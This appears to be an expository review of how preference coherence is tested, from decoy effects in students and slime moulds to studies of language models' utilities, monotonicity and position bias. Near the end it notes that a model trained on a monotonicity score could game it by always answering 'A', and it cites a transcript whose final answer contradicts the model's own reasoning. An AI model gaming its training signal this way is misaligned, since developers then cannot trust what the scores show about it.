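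A tester who offers only pairs of lotteries can't detect whether adding other options changes the agent's preference between the two. If an agent's preferences are fixed and it strictly prefers A to B, it should never take B from a menu that also contains A and C. Economists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It differs from the independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries rather than adding options.

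A weaker condition, regularity, applies to agents whose choices vary. It requires that adding an option to a menu never makes the agent more likely to choose an option already on it. An agent whose ranking changes at random still satisfies regularity, as long as the menu doesn't influence which ranking it has, because an option ranked first of three would also be chosen over either of the other two alone.

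### Decoys

*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) describes a simple way to make people violate regularity. In the study, 153 business students chose among options in six categories: cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic films and television sets. Each option was described by two attributes. For example, one six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. The decoy was a third beer that cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40, so it was plainly worse than the first beer but not the second, which cost more.

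Hardly anyone chose the decoys, but adding one made students more likely to choose the option that was better than the decoy. That option's share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons between groups of students, and by 9.2 percentage points on average. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%.

Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. Leaving out the few who had picked a decoy, students gave the same answer both times in 432 of 541 cases. Of the 109 answers that changed, 69 had favoured the option superior to the decoy when the decoy was present, and 40 had favoured the competing option. If ordinary mistakes and changes of mind are equally likely in both directions, they account for about 80 of these reversals, and the decoys account for the other 29. Attributing all 109 reversals to the decoys would therefore overstate their effect almost fourfold. Huber and colleagues suspect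 that the effect was weaker here because some students simply repeated their earlier answers.

The effect was smallest for lotteries, averaging 2 points, compared with 16 for television sets. These figures come from groups of 40 students or fewer, so the difference may be partly chance. Later marketing research found that decoys typically have no effect when people taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room instead of reading a number. Decoys may therefore affect choices less in some tests than the 9-point average suggests.

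### A hungry slime mould

In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) tested how a decoy affects the choices of the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell with many nuclei and no brain. Their later review, *Brainless but Multi-Headed* (Beekman and Latty, 2015), explains that they wanted to know whether context effects are a by-product of neurons.

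National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* describes an experiment in which Latty and Beekman gave slime moulds a choice between food containing 3% oatmeal in the dark and food containing 5% oatmeal in bright light, which damages them. The slime moulds went to each equally often. Latty and Beekman then added food containing 1% oatmeal, also in the dark and therefore worse than the 3% food. About 80% of the slime moulds now went to the 3% food and about 20% to the 5% food.

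This violates regularity, but it might not violate any of the four axioms. If a slime mould is exactly indifferent between the first two foods, it can break the tie in any way, including by choosing whichever food the decoy makes more attractive. To rule out indifference, a tester could make the brightly lit food richer until the slime moulds clearly preferred it, then see whether the decoy reversed that preference.

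The agent's state is part of the context too. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* describes the decoy effect in slime moulds that the researchers had starved. A well-fed mould might reasonably avoid light no matter how much food it had to give up, just as a thousand ducats are worth less to a rich man than to a pauper. Schuck-Paim and colleagues explain that an option's value to an animal depends on both the option's properties and the animal's state. A tester should therefore keep the state constant while varying the menu, or record the state.

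Context effects can also depend on what we count as the agent. According to Beekman and Latty, individual ants change their preferences when there is a decoy. But *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that colonies of *Temnothorax* ants looking for a nest are immune to this effect in some situations. A colony could therefore score higher than its individual ants.

### Roles and wording

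A language model raises a similar question because it can play many roles. *Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) gave OpenAI's o1-mini different roles through its standing instructions. In each role, the model completed 100 runs of 25 rounds, with 100 points to divide between two goods at varying prices. The basic agent, which had no area of expertise, appears twice in the results.

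| Role | GARP violations | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 99 | 0.92 |
| Basic agent (new) | 70 | 0.85 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.13 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.30 |

Andrews cites this experiment as evidence that expert roles substantially reduce compliance with GARP. The CCEIs support that, but the violation counts don't, because the basic agent violated GARP about as often. Wen also scored each role separately, so the low CCEIs reflect inconsistency within a role. They don't show that the roles have conflicting preferences, since an economist and a biotechnologist with opposite preferences could both score 1.

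The biotechnologist's CCEI is suspiciously low. Two purchases can conflict at that level only if each good cost about eight times as much when the agent bought it as on the other occasion, and the agent spent at least 98% of its points on that good. A role might conceivably make a model buy whatever is most expensive, but an error in recording or processing the answers seems at least as likely.

Another discrepancy is in the figures Wen quotes for comparison from *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Wen gives that paper's GPT model an average CCEI of 0.873, whereas Andrews reports averages above 0.997 in all four of the paper's domains. Wen's experiment is a good reason to test each role separately, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much difference a role makes.

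Other studies suggest that wording matters more than the assigned persona. Chen and colleagues found that their model's scores hardly depended on the age or gender they assigned to it, but did depend on how they worded the choices. Palmer (2025) found that in games about dividing money, changes in framing, such as hiding the social side of the situation, reliably shifted language models towards taking more for themselves, while assigning a persona had a more limited effect.

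### Sen's polite guest

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen argued that we can't tell from choices alone whether a context effect is a defect. Suppose a dinner guest may take an apple from the fruit basket or have nothing. If only one apple is left, she politely takes nothing. If there are two, she takes one. Adding a second apple reverses her choice between the first apple and nothing because she likes apples but doesn't like to take the last one, not because she is confused or fickle.

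In another of Sen's examples, the menu provides information. An acquaintance invites you to tea, and you would rather accept than go home. If he invites you to have either tea or cocaine, you may well go home even though tea is still on offer, because you have learned something about him from the invitation.

Sen argues more generally that choices can't contradict each other the way statements can. "It is raining" and "it is not raining" are inconsistent whatever anyone wants, but taking nothing from one menu and an apple from a larger one is inconsistent only if we assume something about what the guest is trying to do. That assumption has to come from outside the choices.

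This argument seems right about the guest, but it doesn't excuse every reversal. The guest could explain why the last apple is different, and would presumably stand by her choices if we showed her both. A student who buys the cheaper beer because there is an even worse beer on the list would find his choice harder to justify. The best defence Huber and colleagues offer is that the student may assume every beer on the list is popular, and take the decoy as a sign that other people like cheap beer. The student would then be using information from the menu, as in Sen's second example, but the information would be wrong.

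### When a cycle is the best policy

Biologists have found that animals such as honeybees, grey jays and hummingbirds violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) shows in a theoretical model that an animal can violate both this condition and transitivity while getting food at the highest possible rate. This can happen when the animal's current options affect what will be available next. In BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational*, Trimmer, a mathematical biologist, complains that people have simply assumed such behaviour isn't optimal.

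The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares the animal to a property developer who renovates one house at a time. Suppose the developer will retire in a year. House A would take her six months and earn $50,000, house B would take the whole year and earn $60,000, and house C would take six months and earn $70,000. If she doesn't buy A or B now, someone else will, but C will stay on the market.

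When only A and B are for sale, she buys B, because $60,000 is more than $50,000. When only B and C are for sale, she buys C for the same reason. But when only A and C are for sale, she buys A, because she can renovate C afterwards and earn $120,000 in total. She has chosen B over A, C over B and A over C, which is a cycle. When all three houses are for sale, she buys A first, although she would choose B over A if C weren't for sale. All her choices maximise her earnings for the year.

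The cycle disappears if the outcomes are described as a year's earnings instead of houses. A post called *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* likewise interprets the biologists' result as a case in which the presence or absence of an option conveys information. A tester who sees only the purchases may not know which description to use. *Intransitive Choices* (1996) argues that this problem is hard to avoid, because however slightly the menu changes an agent's beliefs, any practicable description of the situation will make some of its choices look cyclic.

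McNamara and colleagues' result shows that a low score needn't mean an animal is badly adapted, but it doesn't establish that honeybees or slime moulds violate the axioms for this reason. An experimenter could check by training animals in a setting where the menu carries no information about what comes next. If they learn to ignore the decoy, they were probably treating it as information. If they don't, a fixed habit of comparing options seems more likely, though that habit may still have benefited their ancestors.

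### An agent with two rankings

Suppose an agent ranks X above Y above Z in one context, and Z above Y above X in another. A tester offers it all three pairs once in each context. Within each context a single ranking explains every choice, so the agent scores 100% in both.

If the tester pools the six answers, the agent has chosen each way once on every pair, so any single ranking predicts exactly three of the answers. This 50% is the lowest possible score, because if a ranking predicts fewer than half of the answers, the reverse ranking predicts more than half. A coin-flipper also scores about 50% in a long test. In a test with only six answers, however, the best ranking predicts 74% of a coin-flipper's answers on average, because the tester chooses the ranking after seeing them. A perfectly orderly agent may therefore score below a random one.

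The pooled score also depends on how often the tester uses each context. If nine tenths of the questions come from the first context, the same agent scores 90%. (How often they switched was also the only difference between Alice and Bob.)

If we treat each option as a different outcome in each context, as with the weekday and weekend holidays, there are six outcomes and the agent scores 100% again. No question compares outcomes from different contexts, so the score under this description always equals the average of the scores within each context. The score therefore gives no new evidence that the agent cares about the context. The six answers fit 20 strict rankings of the six outcomes, and these differ on, for example, whether X in the first context is better than Z in the second.

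The six answers fit at least three interpretations of this agent. It may be one agent with inconsistent preferences. It may be two consistent agents that share a body or a program. Or it may be one consistent agent that treats X in the first context and X in the second as different outcomes, like the last apple and an apple from a full basket.

### Telling the three apart

A tester can distinguish them by asking the agent, while it is in the first context, which option it wants to receive in the second. An agent with richer outcomes will ask for Z, because it already values Z in that context. For example, the dinner guest can say, while the basket is still full, that she wouldn't take an apple if it were the last one.

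If there are two agents, the first will ask for X and may even pay to stop the second from getting its way. People do something similar when they put the alarm clock across the bedroom because they know they will want to stay in bed in the morning. In the evening, they want to prevent the lie-in, rather than seeing it as a good thing that is only available in the morning.

We can also test the richer-outcomes interpretation by predicting choices in new contexts, since it is useful only if some rule connects the contexts. If the guest's rule is to leave the last piece when other people are present, she should also leave the last biscuit in company and take the last apple when she eats alone. We can fit a utility function with a term for "last piece" to half of the contexts and check whether it predicts her choices in the other half. If she is better described as several agents, one for each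 context, the ranking from one context will predict further choices only in that context.

Explanations of context effects can fail this test, as one did in Huber and colleagues' experiment. The decoy beer rated 40 for quality widens the range of quality on the list, which might make the gap between 50 and 70 look smaller. If this were the whole explanation, a decoy rated 30 should have worked even better, but both kinds of decoy raised the favoured option's share by 13 points. The range may still play some part, because a decoy that cost $2.20 and was rated 50 left it unchanged, and decoys of that type added only 4 points.

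The remaining interpretation, a single inconsistent agent, is more plausible if the agent would reject the reversal. The tester can show it both choices and ask whether it wants to keep them, with the same controls as for the other axioms. This interpretation is also more plausible if the reversal depends on something that no sensible goal would make relevant. For instance, *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* finds that cues with no bearing on payoffs change the investment advice that language models give. Describing the model as preferring to recommend different assets after different cues would be no use to someone who wants investment advice. If the agent's answers vary just as much when the context stays the same, the tester has found noise rather than a context effect.

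Each of these interpretations can be right for different features of the same agent. Andrews suggests fixing a language model's role for each batch of questions and testing its consistency within that role, because it isn't clear that its preferences should be the same across roles. This is reasonable when a user has asked for a different character, but less so when the wording changes in a way nobody meant to be significant, because the user would then expect the same agent to answer.

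### Within-context and cross-context scores

One number can't distinguish these cases, so a tester should report two scores. The within-context score is the share of choices in each context that match the best-fitting ranking for that context, averaged over the contexts. The cross-context score is the share of choices in one context that match the best-fitting ranking from another, averaged over both directions. In a study of portfolio choices, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction between coherence about economic content and invariance to economically irrelevant features.

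The table gives both scores and the pooled score for five agents, assuming a long test with three options and equal numbers of choices in two contexts.

| Agent | Within-context | Cross-context | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ranking in both contexts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Swaps its top two options in the second context | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| Reverses its whole ranking in the second context | 100% | 0% | 50% |
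| Has a ranking in the first context, flips coins in the second | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Flips coins in both contexts | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The pooled score is the same for the agent that reverses its ranking and the one that flips coins in both contexts, but the other two scores differ between them. A cross-context score of 0% is also more useful than one of 50%, because once we know that the agent reverses its ranking, we can predict its choices in the second context perfectly from those in the first.

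In a real test, noise alone will make some choices change between contexts. To separate the effect of context from noise, the tester can fit a ranking to half of the rounds in one context, then use it to predict the choices in the other half and in the second context. If it predicts 90% of the remaining choices in the first context and 70% of those in the second, the change of context accounts for the drop of 20 percentage points. Predicting choices that weren't used to fit the ranking also removes the unfair advantage that gave the coin-flipper 74%.

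To test for menu effects, the tester can fit a ranking to choices between pairs and use it to predict choices from menus of three. Random choices would match these predictions one third of the time, instead of half the time as with pairs, so the tester should not average these scores with scores for wording or role.

The cross-context score depends on which contexts the tester includes. Adding several trivial changes, such as a different typeface, would raise the average without making the agent more reliable. The tester should choose contexts that the agent will meet in use, list them before the test, and report the lowest cross-context score as well as the average. Someone who plans to use an agent in only one role can give most weight to the within-context score for that role. Someone who can't control how people will word their questions should look first at the lowest score across wordings.

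## What the tests have found in language models

Language models did very well on early tests of this kind. In 2023 the GPT model that Chen and colleagues tested had average CCEIs above 0.997, but that test was fairly easy and didn't cover expected utility. Researchers have since asked models to compare hundreds of unrelated outcomes, rank moral wrongs and choose between gambles. Those researchers disagree about how coherent the models are, partly because they count different things as violations.

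### Fitting utilities to 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models, from one with half a billion parameters to large systems such as GPT-4o. They used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, including "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability of choosing one outcome over the other. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they concentrated on pairs that seemed closely matched or that involved outcomes with few comparisons so far.

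They then fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. It assumes that the utility of each outcome varies at random around an average μ with variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For example, if the kayak has an average utility of 1, a coffee mug has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose the kayak 84% of the time. The fitted probabilities favour x over y exactly when μ(x) is larger than μ(y), so they can never form a cycle. Any cycles in the language model's answers show up as a poor fit.

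Utility functions fitted the preferences of more capable models better. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and found a correlation of −0.77 between this score and the error of a model's fitted utilities. They also drew sets of three outcomes at random and estimated how often a model's preferences among them formed a cycle. The logarithm of this frequency had a correlation of −0.79 with MMLU score. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sets were cyclic, compared with 25% for an agent that chooses by flipping a coin.

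These results are impressive, but three randomly chosen outcomes are an easy test. Almost any sensible agent will rank an asteroid impact, a kayak and a fall in global poverty without a cycle. The trend also includes models that may have been too small to process the question correctly, and many of the 23 models belong to the same few families, so they aren't 23 independent observations.

The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues used the average confidence of a model's choices as a proxy for completeness, and found that it had a correlation of 0.80 with MMLU scores. However, an agent that is indifferent between two mugs satisfies completeness while choosing each half the time, and a forced choice would hide any incomparability. A model that always answers "A" would also seem to choose each option half the time once the two orders are combined, so rising confidence may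 partly show that better models are less affected by the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues also note that a model's preferences could be decisive but still randomly arranged.

For some of the models, they also trained a simple linear formula to predict an outcome's fitted utility from the model's internal activations as it read a description of that outcome. The formula did little better than chance for small models and approached the accuracy of the fitted utilities for larger ones. This suggests that larger models hold information about the ranking in an accessible form, though it doesn't show that they use it to choose.

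### Improving one feature at a time

A utility function that fits a fixed list of choices may not predict how a model would choose in new cases. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore tested how models choose as one option gradually improves. Their method resembles the small-improvement test. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version, A+, to B.

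They selected 146 statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list, which by their count contained 510. For each statement, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse versions and three better ones by changing a single feature, which produced a ladder of seven steps. Their instructions give the example of a generator whose quality ranges from poor to excellent. They then had GPT-5.5 check the order of each ladder in several ways, and kept the 100 that passed. They compared every step of every ladder with 30 other statements, asking each question 20 times and putting each statement first in half of the trials.

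For each ladder and each comparison statement, this gives seven win rates, p₁ to p₇, which are the shares of trials in which the model chose the ladder's statement. The curve passes the test of strict monotonicity if the win rate never falls from one step to the next:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

If the model chooses the fourth version of the statement in 50% of trials and the better fifth version in only 48%, the curve fails, regardless of its other steps. A model's score is the percentage of its 3,000 curves that pass. The table shows the scores of the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning (writing out thoughts before answering). It also shows the percentage of curves with a statistically significant trend across the seven steps.

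| Model | Strict monotonicity, no reasoning | Strict monotonicity, reasoning | Significant trend, no reasoning | Significant trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
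| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

These scores don't rise steadily with scale. Mini beats the larger Standard model with and without reasoning, and Nano with reasoning beats Standard without it. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, which are much smaller, scored 60.0% and 58.2% without reasoning, about the same as Standard scored with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more coherent, but they didn't test this.

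The evidence that coherence rises with scale is stronger when models compare two steps of the same ladder directly. Without reasoning, Nano agreed with the ladder's order 95.8% of the time, Mini 98.4% and Standard 99.0%, compared with 90.8% for Ministral 3B. Larger models therefore seem better at recognising which version of a statement is preferable, but they don't apply that order reliably when they compare each version with something unrelated. This may be why Mazeika and colleagues found a clear trend and Ajayi and colleagues didn't. Most pairs of outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' study were far apart, whereas the ladders test whether a model's preferences reflect a small improvement.

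### How harsh strict monotonicity is

A curve fails if it dips even once, so even a perfectly coherent model may get a low score if its answers are noisy. Ajayi and colleagues give win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% as an example of a curve that passes. Suppose these are a model's true probabilities of choosing each version, and it answers every question independently. With 20 trials per step, the observed curve will pass only about 40% of the time, because of chance dips. If three neighbouring versions are exactly as good as the comparison statement, those three alone will produce a dip about 76% of the time.

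The real noise was probably smaller. Ajayi and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer nearly every time, and they report that win rates were mostly close to 0 or 1. They also note that the failures were concentrated in certain topics. Without reasoning, models passed on average 68% of the time for statements about life and species but only 38% for personal freedom. This doesn't rule out noise, since models may be closer to indifference on some topics than on others. The samples are also small, with four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion. GPT-5.4 Standard's score on religion rose from 7% to 10% with reasoning because it passed one more curve out of 30.

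The test is too lenient in other ways. A model that always answers "A" chooses each statement in exactly half of the trials at every step, because each statement comes first half the time. Its curves are perfectly flat, so it scores 100% without having any preferences. An agent that flips a coin for every answer also ignores the content of the statements, but it passes only about 0.2% of the time.

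Flat curves also make it harder to interpret the highest score in the table. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed on 80.1% of curves, but only 58.0% of its curves had a significant trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Such a curve can be perfectly sensible. Someone who would rather end a famine than own a generator will prefer ending the famine to every generator on the ladder. But the comparison gives them little opportunity to contradict themselves. (Opus also wrote the ladders, which may have given it an advantage.)

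Most of the failures seem to be local dips in curves that otherwise move in the right direction. On average, the nearest curve without reversals explained 93% of the variation in win rates. Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a formula to 80% of each ladder's comparisons and used it to predict the rest. For about 95% of ladders, knowing which step the model had seen significantly improved the predictions. The base version of GLM-4.5, which was not trained as an assistant, passed only 10.1% of the time, even though steps helped predict its choices for 99% of ladders. Its low score may be partly due to a different scoring method. Ajayi and colleagues used the probabilities it assigned to each answer, which rarely tie exactly, so even the smallest dip counted as a failure.

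The strict monotonicity results are therefore good evidence that models' preferences contain more local inconsistencies than the cycle rates suggested, but they don't measure how serious those inconsistencies are. A tester could find the best-fitting rising curve for each set of answers, simulate a noisy but coherent model that follows it, and report how much more often the real model fails the test. Leaving out curves on which the model always chose the same statement would also help.

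### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning raised the monotonicity score of every GPT-5.4 model, by 17 to 33 percentage points. Part of the rise may come from flatter curves, because fewer curves showed a significant trend when the models reasoned. For Nano, the share of curves with a significant trend fell by only 9 points while the score rose by 33, so flatter curves probably explain less than half of the improvement. For Opus and Nemotron, whose scores rose by 4 and 2 points, they could explain all of it. GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score fell by almost 9 points. When reasoning was on, Ajayi and colleagues also told the models to take their time, so the wording of the question changed along with the reasoning.

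Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, reached a more favourable conclusion using questions about all four axioms. Across several families of models, those that reasoned before answering consistently complied more often than those that didn't. Tak and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to use non-reasoning models in economic settings, because these models often fail basic requirements of rationality. Steering the models towards emotions such as fear and anger lowered compliance modestly.

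Tak and colleagues tested completeness by asking each question twice, with the options in opposite orders. One question offered $100 today or $105 tomorrow. A model passed if it chose the same option both times, and failed if it called the options incomparable or if its choice depended on the order. Only calling the options incomparable suggests that the model can't compare them. A choice that depends on the order might come from a habit of choosing whatever is listed first, which could affect a model with complete preferences whenever two options are close. Tak and colleagues also told the models to answer only "A", "B" or "Indifferent", so a model had to disobey to report that two options were incomparable. If reasoning makes models less sensitive to order or better at following instructions, their completeness scores will rise even if they can't compare any more options than before.

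One set of three transitivity questions concerned a lie that saves a life, a truth that results in a death, and a silence that results in a death. For each pair, the model said which was morally better. The model could rank the options as it liked on such questions, so a higher score on them is better evidence that reasoning makes preferences more orderly.

It is still unclear how a model's answer relates to the reasoning before it. In a sample transcript, a model chooses between receiving $20 and receiving $30. It reasons that the larger amount seems better but that an AI may be unable to have preferences or receive money, and concludes that it should answer "Indifferent". It then answers "B", the $30. A tester would record an ordinary preference for more money, which contradicts the conclusion the model had reached.

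### Rankings that depend on the order of the options

The order of the options matters most in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all without reasoning. Wasson and colleagues showed each model two one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each described a violation of one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. They presented all 21 pairs of principles in both orders, using six sets of descriptions that ranged from most to least severe, which gave 12 records for each model and 60 in all.

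They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so they didn't need to repeat any questions. They then tested each record against three standards. In 36 of the 60 records, the more probable choices formed a ranking, which is the standard Tversky used. The model followed one ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 records. Only 13 records fitted the mixture model, in which rankings can change but are always transitive.

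| Model | Forms a ranking | Follows it at least 90% of the time | Fits the mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| All five models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

The first result is better than it may sound. An agent that chose at random from each of the 21 pairs would produce a ranking only 0.24% of the time. A ranking also requires all 35 sets of three among the seven options to be free of cycles. If just 1% of such sets were cyclic, independently of one another, about 30% of records would contain a cycle. The result is therefore closer than it looks to Mazeika and colleagues' finding that cycles are rare. The 90% standard, however, is too strict for an agent with ties, because the agent will fail if it considers any two wrongs equally bad.

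Wasson and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of a model and a set of descriptions. For one of Grok's sets, the two rankings disagree on 18 of the 21 pairs, and physical harm moves from the worst wrong to the second least bad. A strong preference for one position could produce such a reversal. If the descriptions in every pair follow the same fixed order, a model that always picks the first one will appear to have a perfectly transitive ranking, and the tester will detect the bias only by swapping the descriptions, which reverses the ranking.

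*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measures position bias. In the study, 12 models, all without reasoning, chose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation. Some questions offered two identical portfolios, and each model's answers to these were scored on an index from 0, if it always picked the same label, to 1, if it was equally likely to pick either. GPT-4o scored 0.009, Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.000, and only two of the 12 models scored above 0.3. Choosing by position breaks no axiom when the portfolios are identical. Once the effect of position was averaged out, every model always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and 11 of the 12 ranked at least 95.7% of the relevant sets of three portfolios consistently. The other model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, ranked 85.7% of them consistently.

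The names of two of the study's other measures are easy to misread. Its completeness index is the probability that a model answers with one of the labels on offer. Llama 3.1 70B's score of 0.758 therefore means that it often began its answer with something else, not that it couldn't compare a quarter of the portfolios. The independence measure tests independence of irrelevant alternatives, not the independence axiom. For some models, adding a plainly worse third portfolio considerably changed the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 means they changed by a factor of about 1.2. Such a change reverses a model's usual choice only if the odds of choosing each of the first two were already fairly close.

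Averaging over orders can correct for position bias, but it can also hide instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 records, four of the five models had a transitive ranking and fitted the mixture model. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last. But the average rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok didn't match any of their individual records, and Gemini's average fitted the mixture model although none of its 12 records did. Llama 4 remained intransitive, with cycles in 11 of the 35 sets of three, slightly more than coin flips would produce on average.

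Wasson and colleagues call the average rankings an artefact. This seems right for averages over the six sets of descriptions, because the sets contain different wrongs and therefore different outcomes. The objection is weaker for averages over orders, because the order of two descriptions makes no moral difference and averaging can reveal a preference that the order bias obscured. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over orders, so their utilities may describe a model's typical leanings well, but they are a poorer guide to what it will choose when asked once, in one order.

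Mazeika and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept similar utilities when the language, punctuation, question wording or option labels changed, and they report high correlations. But even with a high correlation over hundreds of very different outcomes, a model can reverse its ranking of many pairs. If the utilities follow a normal distribution and their correlation across two wordings is 0.95, the model will reverse its ranking of about one pair in ten.

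Order effects could also cost users money. The portfolio study warns of money pumps, but those work only if the model's preferences stay cyclic each time the trader repeats the offers. Exploiting order effects is easier. If a model tends to pick the first of several similar products, a seller who controls the order of the list only has to put the most profitable one first.

### How far the tests reach expected utility

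Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models value lotteries at their expected utility, using lotteries such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. The difference shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.91, the strongest of their results on coherence. They found a similar trend (−0.77) when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be the average of the utilities of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely the model thinks each one is.

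The problem with this test is that the scale of the fitted utilities comes from how variable the model's answers are, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derive it from the lotteries that an agent finds exactly as good as a sure thing. Suppose an expected utility maximiser never makes a mistake, and values $100 at 1, $0 at 0 and an even chance of each at 0.5. Its choices among the three depend only on their order, so utilities of 1, 0 and 0.9 would also fit them, and would wrongly suggest that the agent overvalues the lottery by 0.4. The strong trend shows that more capable models treat lotteries more sensibly, but the size of a model's error isn't a reliable measure of how far it is from maximising expected utility.

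Tak and colleagues tested continuity and independence separately, but their sample questions for both axioms include the instruction "Your goal should be to maximize your monetary gain." They explain that they needed to know in advance how the model would rank the lotteries, but the instruction also gives the model a utility function. A model that follows the instruction and calculates the expected amount of money will pass both tests, whatever it would have chosen without it. The tests therefore partly measure how well the model follows instructions and does arithmetic.

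In the continuity test, a model chose between a guaranteed $20 and a gamble that paid $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. Tak and colleagues raised p from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points and penalised models that switched more than once. Like any such sweep, this checks for a single switch rather than for continuity. A model that refused any risk would violate continuity but still pass, because it would switch only at 100%.

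The sample question for independence is also easy. One option pays $30 with a 67% chance, the other pays $20 with a 67% chance, and both pay $10 otherwise. Anyone who wants more money will choose the first, including the many people who violate independence in the common-ratio test. A more demanding test would use the common-ratio choices and leave out the instruction.

Tak and colleagues ran some of their other experiments without that instruction and found that reasoning models still tended to maximise expected money. When Qwen3 4B chose between a sure amount and a gamble, its choice switched sharply where the expected values were equal. It also seemed to use the stated probabilities without distorting them. This is stronger evidence than the compliance scores, though it comes from one small model choosing between simple gains. The same model strongly preferred a bet with known even odds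 to one with unknown odds. That preference alone is compatible with expected utility, since the model might have expected the unknown odds to be worse. To find a violation like Ellsberg's, a tester would also have to offer a bet on the opposite result and see whether the model still preferred the known odds.

The portfolio study goes further by fitting an expected utility function. It values a portfolio at

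V = μ − βR,

where μ is the expected return in per cent, R is the expected value of the squared return, and β measures aversion to risk. This equals the expected value of x − βx², so V is the expected utility of a return x under a quadratic utility function. The formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the strength of preference of seven models with openly available weights. However, the study described each portfolio only by its return and standard deviation, and never asked whether a preference survives mixing. A rule that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the return might fit similarly well, and that rule violates expected utility.

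The newest models these studies tested for coherence are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 was used only to judge the ladders. None of the studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. The moral and portfolio studies also didn't test models with reasoning, so it isn't known whether reasoning would reduce the order effects they found.

### Training models to be coherent

Andrews proposes penalising violations of the axioms in training. A developer would have a model make a batch of related choices, compute how badly those choices violate the axioms, and adjust the model to reduce that figure. Ajayi and colleagues likewise suggest that their ladders could be used to reward coherence.

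The details of the score would matter more in training than in testing, because the model would learn whatever behaviour raises its score. A model rewarded only for strict monotonicity could learn to answer "A" every time. A developer could prevent this by also requiring the model to choose the better of two steps from the same ladder, which a model that ignores the content would get right only half the time. It would be harder to ensure that the model reverses the right preference when it removes a cycle.

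Andrews also cautions that coherence does not determine an agent's objective. Two models in the portfolio study illustrate this. Qwen 3 14B and Ministral 3 8B were both highly consistent, with transitivity scores of 0.983 and 0.994, but their fitted β values imply different choices between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 10% return with a standard deviation of 35%. With a β of 0.003, Qwen values the first at 4.6 and the second at 6.0, so it should choose the riskier option. Ministral has a β of 0.011 and values them at 3.6 and −4.6, so it should choose the safer one.

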